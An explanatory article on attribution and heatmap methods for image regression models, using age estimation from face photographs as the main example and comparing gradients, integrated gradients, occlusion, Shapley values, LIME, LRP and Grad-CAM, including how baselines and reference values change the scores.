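# Attribution methods for explaining image regression models and their reliability

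## What does it mean to explain a number predicted from an image?

In image regression, a machine learning model takes a picture and predicts a number on a continuous scale, such as a person's age, the severity of a disease or the number of pedestrians in a street. In image classification, the model instead picks from a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" and "dog". Most image regression models today are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why a model predicted an age of 52 for one photograph and 31 for another. Attribution methods try to explain part of this after training by giving each part of the picture a score for its share in the prediction.

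Researchers developed most attribution methods for classifiers. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) reviews what has to change when the output is a number. Its main image example is a network that predicts age from a photograph of a face.

### From photograph to number

Age estimation usually starts with software that finds the face, crops the picture around it and normalises the crop, according to *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace* (2025). Letzgus and colleagues' dataset had about 20,000 photographs of aligned and centred faces, each 200 by 200 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network's input is 120,000 numbers.

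A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters across the grid, and a filter's output is large wherever the local patch matches its pattern. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger patterns such as the outline of an eye or the texture of skin. For this part Letzgus and colleagues took VGG-16, an older network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs called ImageNet. A pretrained network in this role is a backbone. On top of it they put a small regression head: 256 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the backbone's features and outputs zero if the sum is negative, followed by a single neuron that produces the age:

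$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{256} w_j a_j + b$$

Here $a_j$ is the output of neuron $j$, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. A two-class classifier would map this sum to a value between 0 and 1 and treat it as a probability. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) explains that regression models usually leave the sum unchanged, so the output can be any number. A prediction of 52 years is therefore a weighted sum of 256 neuron outputs. This describes the last step completely, but it is nearly useless as an explanation because nobody knows what each of those outputs represents in the photograph.

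The weights come from training on photographs of people whose ages are known. Letzgus and colleagues adjusted them to minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between predicted and true age. Squaring makes large misses expensive: one error of ten years costs as much as four errors of five. It also fixes what the network is aiming at. Suppose that people of several different ages could all have produced the same photograph $x$. The expected squared error of a guess $\hat{y}$ is

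$$\mathbb{E}[Y^2 \mid x] - 2\hat{y}\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] + \hat{y}^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $\hat{y} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]$. The best possible output is the average age of the people who look like that. If half of them are 40 and half are 60, the best output is 50, an age that none of them has. (Training on absolute error leads to the median instead.)

Linear regression trained with squared error also pulls predictions toward the average of the training labels, as Lee and Chen (2026) show in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*. Among people whose true value is $y$, the average prediction is $\mu + R^2(y - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the model accounts for. With a mean age of 40 and an $R^2$ of 0.8, 80-year-olds are predicted to be 72 on average and 10-year-olds 16. Lee and Chen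 prove this only for linear models, but the last layer of the age network is a linear model on 256 features, so its predictions should behave in much the same way. This matters when reading explanations of extreme predictions, because such an explanation accounts for why the network returned 72, not why the person is 80.

Errors of about this size are normal. In 2014 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested age estimation software on six million images, and the most accurate algorithm was off by 4.3 years on average. By October 2024 the best average error in NIST's ongoing evaluation was about 2.75 years on application and border-crossing photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*.

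### Attributions and heatmaps

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature, that divides the credit or blame for a single prediction among those features. In an image, the features are pixels or larger regions. A heatmap, or saliency map, shows these numbers as colours over the image. Letzgus and colleagues use red for pixels that raise the predicted age and blue for pixels that lower it.

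Suppose a network estimates from a photo of a face that the person is 52, and the explanation starts from 40. The explanation then has to account for the 12-year difference. A method might assign +9 years to the area around the eyes, +5 to the mouth and jaw, and −2 to the hairline. These scores add up to 12, a property called conservation. It is harder to decide what the starting point should be, and the choice can change the whole attribution map.

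A saliency map marks locations in an image without identifying the features there. *Facial Age Estimation* (2025), a research roadmap for the technology, describes the demand on developers to state which facial characteristics led to the system's estimate. It cautions that saliency maps may not correspond to concepts people can describe. For example, a red patch around the eyes could reflect wrinkles, drooping lids, a spectacle frame or a shadow.

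### What changes when the output is not a class

The mathematics changes little between explaining a classifier and explaining a regression model. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, treats regression as the case of a network with one output, and the formulas for classifiers carry over. The difficulty lies in interpreting the result. Letzgus and colleagues illustrated the contrast between regression and classification by training a classifier on the same face photographs to separate people over 50 from everyone else.

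Age is measured in years, so if a regression method satisfies conservation, its scores are in years too, and a claim such as "nine years from the eye region" could in principle be shown to be false. A classifier's raw score has no such unit, and users mostly check which regions of its heatmap are brightest and ignore the values. The regression method has to meet a higher standard, since a map can rank the regions correctly and still have the amounts badly wrong. A correct total is not enough either, because, as Letzgus and colleagues point out, anyone can rescale any set of scores until the total is right, and the rescaled scores are unlikely to reflect what each feature contributed.

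A regression model also has no decision boundary. An explanation of the over-50 classifier would naturally address why a face fell on one side of the boundary, but a predicted age of 52 has no boundary to fall on either side of. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, Ha and Bender (2025) edited face photographs to change the predicted age. An edit aimed at a classifier succeeds as soon as the prediction flips, whereas theirs had to move the prediction to a chosen age, such as 80. They give this as the reason their images scored worse on a standard measure of realism than images made for classifiers.

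One way around the problem is to cut the age scale into bins and explain a classifier instead, and many age estimation systems do work with bins. But Letzgus and colleagues note that many different functions can share one decision boundary and differ everywhere else. A model that returns 51 for every face over 50 makes the same over-50 decisions as a model that returns the right age, so an explanation of the decision may not explain the predicted age. Classifiers also provide some information that regression models lack. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, observe that a class probability gives a rough indication of confidence, even if a poorly calibrated one. The age network outputs only a number, so a prediction of 52 looks the same whether the portrait is sharp or blurred.

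Finally, an explanation should include both the parts of a face that raise the predicted age and the parts that lower it. With classifiers, people often want only the evidence in favour of the class, and some methods are built to show only that. Grad-CAM, a popular one, sets all negative values to zero. Applied unchanged to the age network, it would remove every feature that made the person look younger. If smooth skin lowers the prediction by 15 years and grey hair raises it by 15, the two cancel in the output, but the map would show only the grey hair. Higgs and colleagues compared several families of methods on a small physical system and found that the families differed most sharply in the sign of their scores. People often average absolute values to make a plot cleaner, but this discards the sign.

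### Use, appearance and cause

People looking at a heatmap for an age prediction tend to treat three separate questions as one: what the network's output depended on, whether the map looks sensible, and what makes a person's face age.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but its terms have spread well beyond them. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse them. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model arrived at it. This may be worse than no explanation,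 because it gives the judge a reason to trust the prediction.

The same mistake is easy to make with the age network. People know that skin around the eyes wrinkles with age, so a procedure that painted the eyes red on every photograph without using the network would produce plausible maps. Asking people to rate the maps would not reveal that the network played no part in them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew what the model relied on would not need the explanation.

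Conversely, a map that looks wrong may still be accurate. In Molnar's chapter, VGG-16 labels a photograph of a dog beside a book as "greyhound", and Grad-CAM highlights only the book. The map may be wrong, or the network may have responded to the book, in which case the map accurately describes a bad model. The picture alone cannot show which is true, and Molnar concludes that there is no ground truth to check against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg add that no explanation simpler than the model can be faithful on every input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input, which seems right for face photographs too.

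A feature can affect a model's prediction without causing the quantity being predicted. When Ha and Bender used image-editing software to add glasses to photographs of faces, the predicted age rose by seven years on average. Glasses don't make people older, but the regressor's output depends on them, presumably because older people in its training photographs wore them more often, so a faithful heatmap should mark them. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that most attribution methods measure associations. Reading the scores as causal effects requires assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state and data satisfy even more rarely.

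Good predictions do not close this gap. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations, almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9999$). Because the equations are known, they could calculate each variable's actual influence on the outcome without the network. The network's attributions sometimes differed most from these known influences where its forecasts were best. We can't run the same check on the age network because we have no such equations for faces.

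### What the labels allow

A network trained with squared error tends to predict the average label for a given photograph, so the meaning of its output depends on who or what supplied the labels.

Age is a measured label that comes from a date of birth and, apart from clerical errors, is a fact about the person. A network trained on age labels can at most learn the average age of people who look a certain way in photographs like those in its training set. Any visible feature that correlates with age in that set, including glasses, can contribute to the prediction. The set's composition also affects the prediction, and the set that Letzgus and colleagues used is skewed toward young faces.

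Other labels are self-reported, such as where people place themselves on a left-right political scale. Here a network can at most learn the average answer given by people with similar photographs. If some respondents slightly misstate their views, or two groups interpret the scale differently, that becomes part of the target. The photographs may also contain little information about the answer. Kosinski's *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021) used photographs of over a million people and correctly distinguished the liberal from the conservative in 72% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. That task only required choosing between two groups, rather than predicting a position on a scale.

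The third kind of label comes from other people's ratings of the image, and apparent personality is the standard example. A network trained on these labels can at most learn the raters' average impression of a face. The training data does not include whether the person has the trait.

The public dataset APPA-REAL shows how far impressions of age differ from real age, because it records both for the same photographs, nearly 8,000 of them. About 38 people guessed the age in each picture, which makes the average guess very stable, with a standard error of 0.3 years according to *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020). The average can still be wrong, because raters tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people, as *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026) reports. Adding more raters with the same bias would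 not remove the error, but researchers can correct for it when they have both labels. *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression* (2019) describes a network that first predicts the apparent age and then adjusts it toward the real one, using attributes such as gender, facial expression and makeup.

Personality ratings can't be corrected against a recorded fact, as age estimates can be against a date of birth. People tend to agree about the character they see in a stranger's face, but according to the review *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, these impressions have limited accuracy at best. A network could therefore reproduce the raters' average almost exactly and still predict the person's actual personality poorly. A faithful heatmap of its output would mark the features associated with the raters' impressions, which may include signs of something other than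 personality. For example, *Person Perception Biases Exposed* examines whether a person's apparent age influenced how raters judged their personality in First Impressions, a widely used set of apparent-personality labels.

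## How do attribution methods turn a predicted number into a heatmap?

An attribution method works only with the trained model, a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a number. Some methods calculate how the output would change with a tiny change in each pixel. Others cover parts of the image and run the model again, and still others trace the output backwards through the layers. Two methods can give different maps for the same prediction without either containing a mistake. The reasons are easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

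Suppose a photograph has only three patches, the eyes, the mouth and the hair, and each patch has a single brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Call these $a$, $b$ and $c$, and let the predicted age be

$$f = 40 + 20a + 10b - 14c.$$

For a photograph with patch brightnesses (0.75, 0.4, 0.5), the prediction is 40 + 15 + 4 − 7 = 52 years. This model is too simple for real use, but because it is a sum, each patch's contribution is unambiguous once the starting point is fixed.

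### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each pixel:

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In the three-patch model, the slopes are 20, 10 and −14 for every photograph. They are in years per unit of brightness, so they measure sensitivity, not each patch's share of the prediction. Their sum, 16, has no useful meaning. Slopes are attractive because they take little compute. One forward and one backward pass through an age network gives the slopes for all 120,000 inputs.

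The gradient can be zero for a feature that strongly affects the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The same would happen in a network that predicts age if wrinkles added years only up to a certain depth. The gradient map would then leave the deepest wrinkles blank.

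Gradients are also noisy. Training gives a network no incentive to have smooth slopes, as *Saliency Maps* explains, so they can differ sharply between two nearly identical images. SmoothGrad adds random noise $g_i$ to $n$ copies of the image and averages the maps:

$$R_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x + g_i)$$

The usual settings are 50 noisy copies of the image, with noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range. Averaging over the copies makes the map cleaner, but the map still measures only how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. In the three-patch model, averaging changes nothing because each slope is the same for every input.

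Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value gives a score in years:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For the example photograph, the scores are 15, 4 and −7, which add up to the 12-year difference between 40 and 52. They match the difference because the model is linear. They would also match it in a network of ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative sums) if the network had no constant terms. In most other networks the scores don't add up to the right total, and the flat function above still gets a score of 2 × 0 = 0.

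### Integrated gradients and the baseline image

Input times gradient measures every patch from black without mentioning it. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, makes the starting point an explicit choice, the baseline image $x'$:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In practice, the software blends the baseline into the photograph in small steps. If the baseline is black, the steps are increasingly bright copies of the photograph. The software calculates the gradient at each step, averages the results for each pixel, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel's value from baseline to photograph. For the flat function, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope of ½ times the change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals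 the full change in the function's output.

The scores always satisfy conservation, which this literature calls completeness:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues consider conservation clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that conservation gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Integrated gradients requires between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per image.

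The same photograph and the same model give very different scores from different baselines:

| Baseline image | Prediction for baseline | Eyes | Mouth | Hair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0, 0) | 40 | +15 | +4 | −7 | 12 |
| Average face (0.5, 0.4, 0.75) | 43.5 | +5 | 0 | +3.5 | 8.5 |
| The photograph's own mean brightness (0.55 in each patch) | 48.8 | +4 | −1.5 | +0.7 | 3.2 |

All three rows are correct. Brighter hair lowers the prediction in this model. The hair in the photograph is brighter than black, so against a black baseline it lowers the prediction by seven years. It is darker than the average face's hair, so against that baseline it raises the prediction by three and a half years. The mouth matches the average face, so its attribution is zero. Readers therefore can't interpret a blue patch of hair on a heatmap without knowing the baseline.

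A black image is a common default baseline, but it suits age models poorly. Because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a pixel that is black in the photograph gets a score of zero however much the model relies on it. This affects pupils, dark hair and the frames of glasses. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the prediction itself. Object classifiers return roughly zero for a black image, but there is no reason to expect an age network to do so, and for age, an output of zero means a newborn rather than a neutral prediction.

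One remedy is to average the scores over many baselines, such as a few hundred other faces. The averaged scores add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction for the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows. For example, averaging the first two rows of the table gives 10, 2 and −1.75, which add up to 10.25. Averaging makes the result depend less on any single image, but someone still has to choose the faces. The next section covers the further problems with choosing an age, rather than an image, to compare with.

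### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a patch $P$, runs the network again and records the change:

$$R_P = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } P})$$

Covering the three patches in turn with black gives 15, 4 and −7 again. The user chooses the size of the cover. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied models that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They averaged the results for squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide, centred on every pixel in turn. An image of 224 by 224 pixels needs about 150,000 runs of the network, and the process took around two hours per image for 60 trained models.

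When patches interact, their scores no longer add up to their combined effect on the prediction. Suppose a face has wrinkles beside both eyes, and a network adds ten years to the predicted age if it finds wrinkles beside either one. Covering one eye changes nothing because the other is enough, so both eyes score zero. If the network instead adds the ten years only when it finds wrinkles beside both eyes, covering either one removes all ten, and the scores add up to 20.

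Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by testing each patch in every possible combination with the others. If there are $N$ patches and $S$ stands for a set of patches left visible, the score of patch $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big].$$

This is the average change from revealing patch $i$, taken over all possible orders of revealing the patches. Each eye gets five years in both cases above. The scores are always conservative, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra patch. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 to 20 inputs. Cutting a face into 15 regions already requires 32,768 runs of the network, so most users test a random sample of combinations. Many of the test images are also strange, such as a face with no eyes or mouth, and nothing in training determined how the network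 should respond to them.

Conservation does not settle which method is right, because methods that satisfy it can still give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first input, because raising the second alone would not change the output at any point on the path. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who were advocating integrated gradients, concede that preferring either method is "somewhat subjective".

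LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, covers many regions at once and fits a simple model to the results. The general recipe, which *TorchEsegeta* (2021) sets out, allows any model that people can read, such as a decision tree, and trades its errors off against its complexity. For a numerical output, Re Depaolini and Hasson used a linear model. They cut each image into at most 150 superpixels, which are compact regions of similar colour and texture. They then made 1,200 copies of the image. Each copy kept any given superpixel with a probability of 0.7 and showed the image's mean colour in place of the rest. After running the network on all the copies, they fitted

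$$g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if region $k$ is visible and 0 if it is covered. The fit minimises the squared gap between $g$ and the network's outputs, gives more weight to copies that keep more of the image, and includes a penalty on large coefficients. The map shows $\beta_k$, a signed amount in the units of the prediction.

These coefficients add up to the change in $g$ between a fully covered and a fully visible image. This sum matches the change in the network's output only if $g$ fits well, so Re Depaolini and Hasson measured the fit for every image and took it into account when interpreting the maps. Choosing the mean colour also sets the baseline. This baseline corresponds to the last row of the table, where the mouth lowers the predicted age, although it raises the predicted age when the baseline is black.

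*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed within each superpixel. The two methods would therefore tend to agree whether or not either explains the model well. This is a reason for caution about treating agreement between LIME and a gradient method as independent confirmation, as people sometimes do.

### Working backwards through the layers

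Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the predicted number and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. If neuron $k$ holds a share $R_k$ of the prediction, neuron $j$ in the layer below receives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k,$$

where $z_{jk}$ is neuron $j$'s contribution to neuron $k$. In the simplest version this is the output of $j$ times the weight of the connection. A neuron that supplied a third of the input to $k$ gets a third of $k$'s share. The whole calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, which is why it suits large image networks.

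The simplest version gives the same noisy map as input times gradient. Other versions give extra weight to positive contributions, and Letzgus and colleagues report that their scores are steadier and closer to Shapley values. In the convolutional layers of their age network, they used a version that passes shares down only through positive contributions, so the layers near the output determine whether a pixel's score is positive or negative.

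The rule also has to specify how to handle constant terms. In the three-patch model, 40 of the 52 predicted years come from a constant, not from any patch. If the rule treats the constant as one more neuron, the constant gets the 40 years and the patches get 15, 4 and −7. If the rule leaves the constant out, it divides all 52 years among the patches, and their scores become 65, 17.3 and −30.3. These scores add up to the prediction, but they credit the eyes with more years than the model predicted for the whole face.

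Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that LRP depends on how a network is wired, so two networks that return the same number for every possible image can still get different LRP maps. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values depend only on the outputs. Letzgus and colleagues use this dependence on wiring by rewriting the last layers of the age network in an equivalent form to obtain LRP scores relative to a chosen age. The rewritten network predicts the same ages, so a user who wants to know what the prediction depends on has to accept that the scores also depend on how the layers are arranged.

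Grad-CAM also works backwards but stops at the last convolutional layer. There, each feature map $A^k$ is a small grid of one filter's outputs. For a numerical output $y$ and a grid with $Z$ positions, the formulas are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per filter. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero, and enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the photograph. In VGG-16 the grid is only 14 by 14, so enlarging it produces the soft, rounded blobs that make Grad-CAM maps easy to read.

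If a network averages each feature map and outputs a weighted sum of those averages plus a constant, its Grad-CAM values before the ReLU step add up to the output minus that constant. The age network has a layer of 256 neurons between the averaging and the output, so its values are not guaranteed to add up this way.

| Method | Do the scores add up? | Runs of the network per image |
|---|---|---|
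| Gradient | No | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad | No | About 50 of each |
| Input times gradient | Only in linear models and ReLU networks without constants | 1 of each |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 20 to 300 of each |
| Occlusion | Only if patches do not interact | 1 forward per position of the cover |
| Shapley values | Yes | $2^N$ forward for $N$ regions, fewer with sampling |
| LIME | As far as the linear model fits | About 1,000 forward |
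| LRP | Yes, if the rule leaves out constants | 1 of each |
| Grad-CAM | Only in some networks, and without the ReLU | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |

### Habits that remove the sign

All of these methods except Grad-CAM produce positive and negative scores. Heatmaps usually omit the sign because they follow conventions from classification.

Selvaraju and colleagues used a ReLU to remove negative values because they wanted to find the object that a class name refers to, and negative values probably belonged to other objects in the picture. When they used the maps to draw boxes around named objects, the error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. Their reason for using it does not apply to a predicted age, which has no competing classes. If each patch of the example were one cell of the grid, the map would show 15, 4 and 0, which add up to 19 years when the actual difference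 is 12. Absolute values would give 15, 4 and 7, and the hair would appear to make the person look older.

Adapting the method to regression is easy. *Predicting the failure of two-dimensional silica glasses* (2022) replaced the class score with a numerical output, and Re Depaolini and Hasson also left out the ReLU, so that red regions raise the predicted rating and blue regions lower it. In *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation*, Govi (2023) used absolute values to find which regions mattered at all to a model that predicts an object's position and rotation. This is reasonable for an angle, since turning left is no better or worse than turning right, but it would be a strange choice for age or disease severity.

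Other studies keep the classification version. In *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity*, Sun, Dalton and colleagues (2025) predicted the ages of 708 people between 36 and 90 from brain scans. Their input recorded how closely activity in each part of the brain follows activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They explained the predictions with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that gives each position its own weight and combines several layers. It sets negative values to zero twice, first in the gradients and then in the weighted sum. Sun and colleagues describe the brighter regions as having more influence on the prediction, but the maps contain only features that push the predicted age up. For a 38-year-old, they may omit much of what mattered, because they don't show the features that kept the prediction low. The maps looked similar across age groups, which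 the researchers took as a sign that LayerCAM is stable, but the similarity could also arise because the method shows only age-raising features in every group.

A map without negative values can still locate important regions. *IECLA* (2026), which scores how much each region of an image contributes to an emotion, found that such maps were sometimes competitive on that task. It excluded them from its tests of direction because they cannot represent opposing evidence.

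Some software instead draws two maps, one for features that raise the output and one for features that lower it. Together they preserve all the information if they share a colour scale. If the program scales each map to its own maximum, the eyes (15 years) and the hair (−7) appear equally strong. Rescaling a single signed map can shift its zero point. Re Depaolini and Hasson describe rescaling their occlusion maps so that the lowest value becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. Applied to 15, 4 and −7, this formula turns the mouth's four years into zero. Dividing by the largest absolute value would leave zero unchanged.

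### A map of small gradients

Feng, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating brain age based on a healthy population with deep learning*, made a more unusual change to Grad-CAM by highlighting the places where the gradient was small. They did this to show which parts of the brain their network used to predict age from three-dimensional MRI scans. The network's average error was 4.06 years.

They used a software package called keras-vis. Its documentation, *What is Saliency?*, suggests three maps for a regression model, showing what increases the output, what decreases it and what maintains it. For the third, the package replaces each gradient $g$ with $|1/g|$. In the three-patch model, the slopes 20, 10 and −14 become 0.05, 0.1 and 0.07, so the mouth, which has the weakest effect, scores highest. If a patch of wall behind the person had a slope of 0.001, it would score 1,000, ten thousand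 times as much as the mouth.

The idea has some merit. Where the slope is near zero, small changes barely affect the prediction, so "maintains" is a fair description. Deep wrinkles on the flat part of the curve have a slope of zero but may account for many years of the predicted age, and this map would show them where an ordinary gradient map would not. But the wall also has a slope near zero, because the network doesn't use it, so the map cannot distinguish features that determined the prediction from those that had no effect. Grad-CAM also multiplies the feature maps by the weights, so the map is brightest where a pattern is strongly present and the output barely responds to it.

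The package's own worked example, *Visualizing attention on self driving car*, shows how easily such a map can mislead. A model predicted a steering value of −0.93, a left turn. The "maintain" map highlighted an area at the right of the picture that contained some objects, and the author guessed that the car would turn away from them even without a lane marking. When the author erased the marking, the model still steered left, at −1.00. The author then drew a "maintain" map of the edited picture and concluded from it that the objects were the cause. But the second map has the same weakness as the first, and the new steering value shows only that the model could turn left without the marking. The author would have had to erase the objects to test whether they were the cause.

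Feng and colleagues averaged their maps within five-year age groups and saw a focus on the frontal lobe. They got better evidence by training separate networks on one part of the brain at a time. The network trained on the frontal lobe had the smallest average error, 5.33 years, against 5.81 for the temporal lobe and 7.66 for the occipital lobe. This indicates that frontal regions contain a lot of information about age, but it does not establish that the whole-brain network relied on them, which the maps were meant to show.

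### Why rescaled scores are not faithful

Scores can be rescaled to satisfy conservation and still be wrong. The slopes in the three-patch model add up to 16, and the difference to explain is 12. Multiplying each slope by 0.75 gives 15, 7.5 and −10.5, which add up to 12. The score for the eyes happens to be right, but the mouth gets almost twice its true amount and the hair one and a half times. Giving each patch four years would also produce the right total. Conservation is a single equation, so it cannot determine the 120,000 scores for an age network.

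Rescaling multiplies every score by the same factor, so it can't correct their proportions, which are usually what is wrong. It can't restore the hair's score after a ReLU has set it to zero. It also can't convert an explanation from one baseline to another, because no positive factor turns the hair's score of −7 against black into its score of +3.5 against the average face. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give scores that add up to the right total without rescaling, because they calculate each score from changes in the model's output as the input changes from the baseline to the image.

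Letzgus and colleagues measured how much this matters on five small datasets with 4 to 13 inputs, where they could calculate Shapley values for comparison. One way they got LRP scores relative to a new starting value was to multiply the old scores by a constant so that they added up to the right total. On their error scale, where random scores adjusted to the right total get 1, the rescaled explanations ranged from 0.21 to 0.83, so the worst was only slightly better than random. Rewriting the network's last layers instead gave a lower error in all 15 comparisons, by about 22% overall. Shapley values are themselves one attribution method among several, so the experiment measures closeness to Shapley values and not faithfulness as such.

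## Why must an explanation say "higher than what"?

The network also predicts an age for any baseline image, and the scores divide up the difference between that age and the one predicted for the photograph. But people who question a prediction usually start with an age rather than an image. Someone whose passport gives an age of 40 may ask why the network predicted 52 instead of 40. Letzgus and colleagues call 40 the reference value in this example, and argue that the user has to supply it because a regression model has no decision boundary to serve as a default.

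### The case for choosing a reference value

Their argument is mainly about relevance. Many methods start from zero, often implicitly, and an explanation of a high age then mostly describes coarse effects. A 96-year-old's face differs from a newborn's in almost every part, so almost every part gets a large share of the 96 years. Starting from 80 leaves only 16 years to explain, so the map can show what makes a very old face look older than an old one.

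Letzgus and colleagues illustrate this with an auction. The output is the selling price, which is the highest bid:

$$y = \max(P_1, P_2), \qquad P_1 = 1100, \quad P_2 = 900.$$

Shapley values average what each bidder adds to the price across the two possible orders of arrival. Bidder 1 adds 1100 when arriving first and 200 when arriving second, which averages 650. Bidder 2 adds 900 when arriving first and nothing when arriving second, which averages 450. The scores add up to the price of 1100, and they reasonably explain why the item sold for 1100 rather than for nothing.

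Now suppose the seller thinks the item is worth 1000 and will not accept less. Bidder 2 was unwilling to pay even 1000, so bidder 1 should get credit for all of the extra 100 and bidder 2 for none. Rescaling the old scores to add up to 100 gives 59.1 and 40.9, which still credits bidder 2 with about two fifths of a profit that bidder 2 did not help produce.

Climate research provides an independent example with much larger inputs. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a network on simulated maps of a year's temperatures, each with 10,512 pixels. The network returned the global average temperature with natural year-to-year fluctuations removed. For one map of 2022 it returned 15.4°C, and they explained this number against four baseline maps:

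| Baseline map | Network's output | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4 | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3 | Land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, North Pacific and Southern Ocean |

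The Himalayas were important in explaining why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but not in explaining why the Earth is not at 0°C. Integrated gradients and an approximation to Shapley values gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline, so the differences came from the baselines rather than the methods. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that researchers who compare two methods with different baselines can mistake answers to different questions for a disagreement.

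They chose images, and each image brought its own reference value. Starting from a value is harder.

### Why subtracting the reference value is not enough

The obvious step is to subtract the reference value $\tilde{y}$ from the output and explain the result:

$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde{y}$$

For the auction, $g$ is 100, which is the right total. But subtracting a constant doesn't change the result of a method that works with differences. $g$ is −1000 with no bidders, 100 with bidder 1 alone, −100 with bidder 2 alone and 100 with both, so the Shapley values are still 650 and 450. Gradients don't change either, since a constant has no slope, and neither do integrated gradients as long as the baseline stays the same.

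These methods need a new starting input for which $g$ is zero, which Letzgus and colleagues call a root point. For an age network and a reference value of 45, this is any image that the network scores at 45, and there are usually a great many. In the three-patch model of the previous section, where $f = 40 + 20a + 10b - 14c$, two of them give completely different explanations of the same 52-year prediction:

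| Image with a predicted age of 45 | Eyes | Mouth | Hair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker eyes, black mouth and hair (0.25, 0, 0) | +10 | +4 | −7 | 7 |
| Same eyes and mouth, white hair (0.75, 0.4, 1) | 0 | 0 | +7 | 7 |

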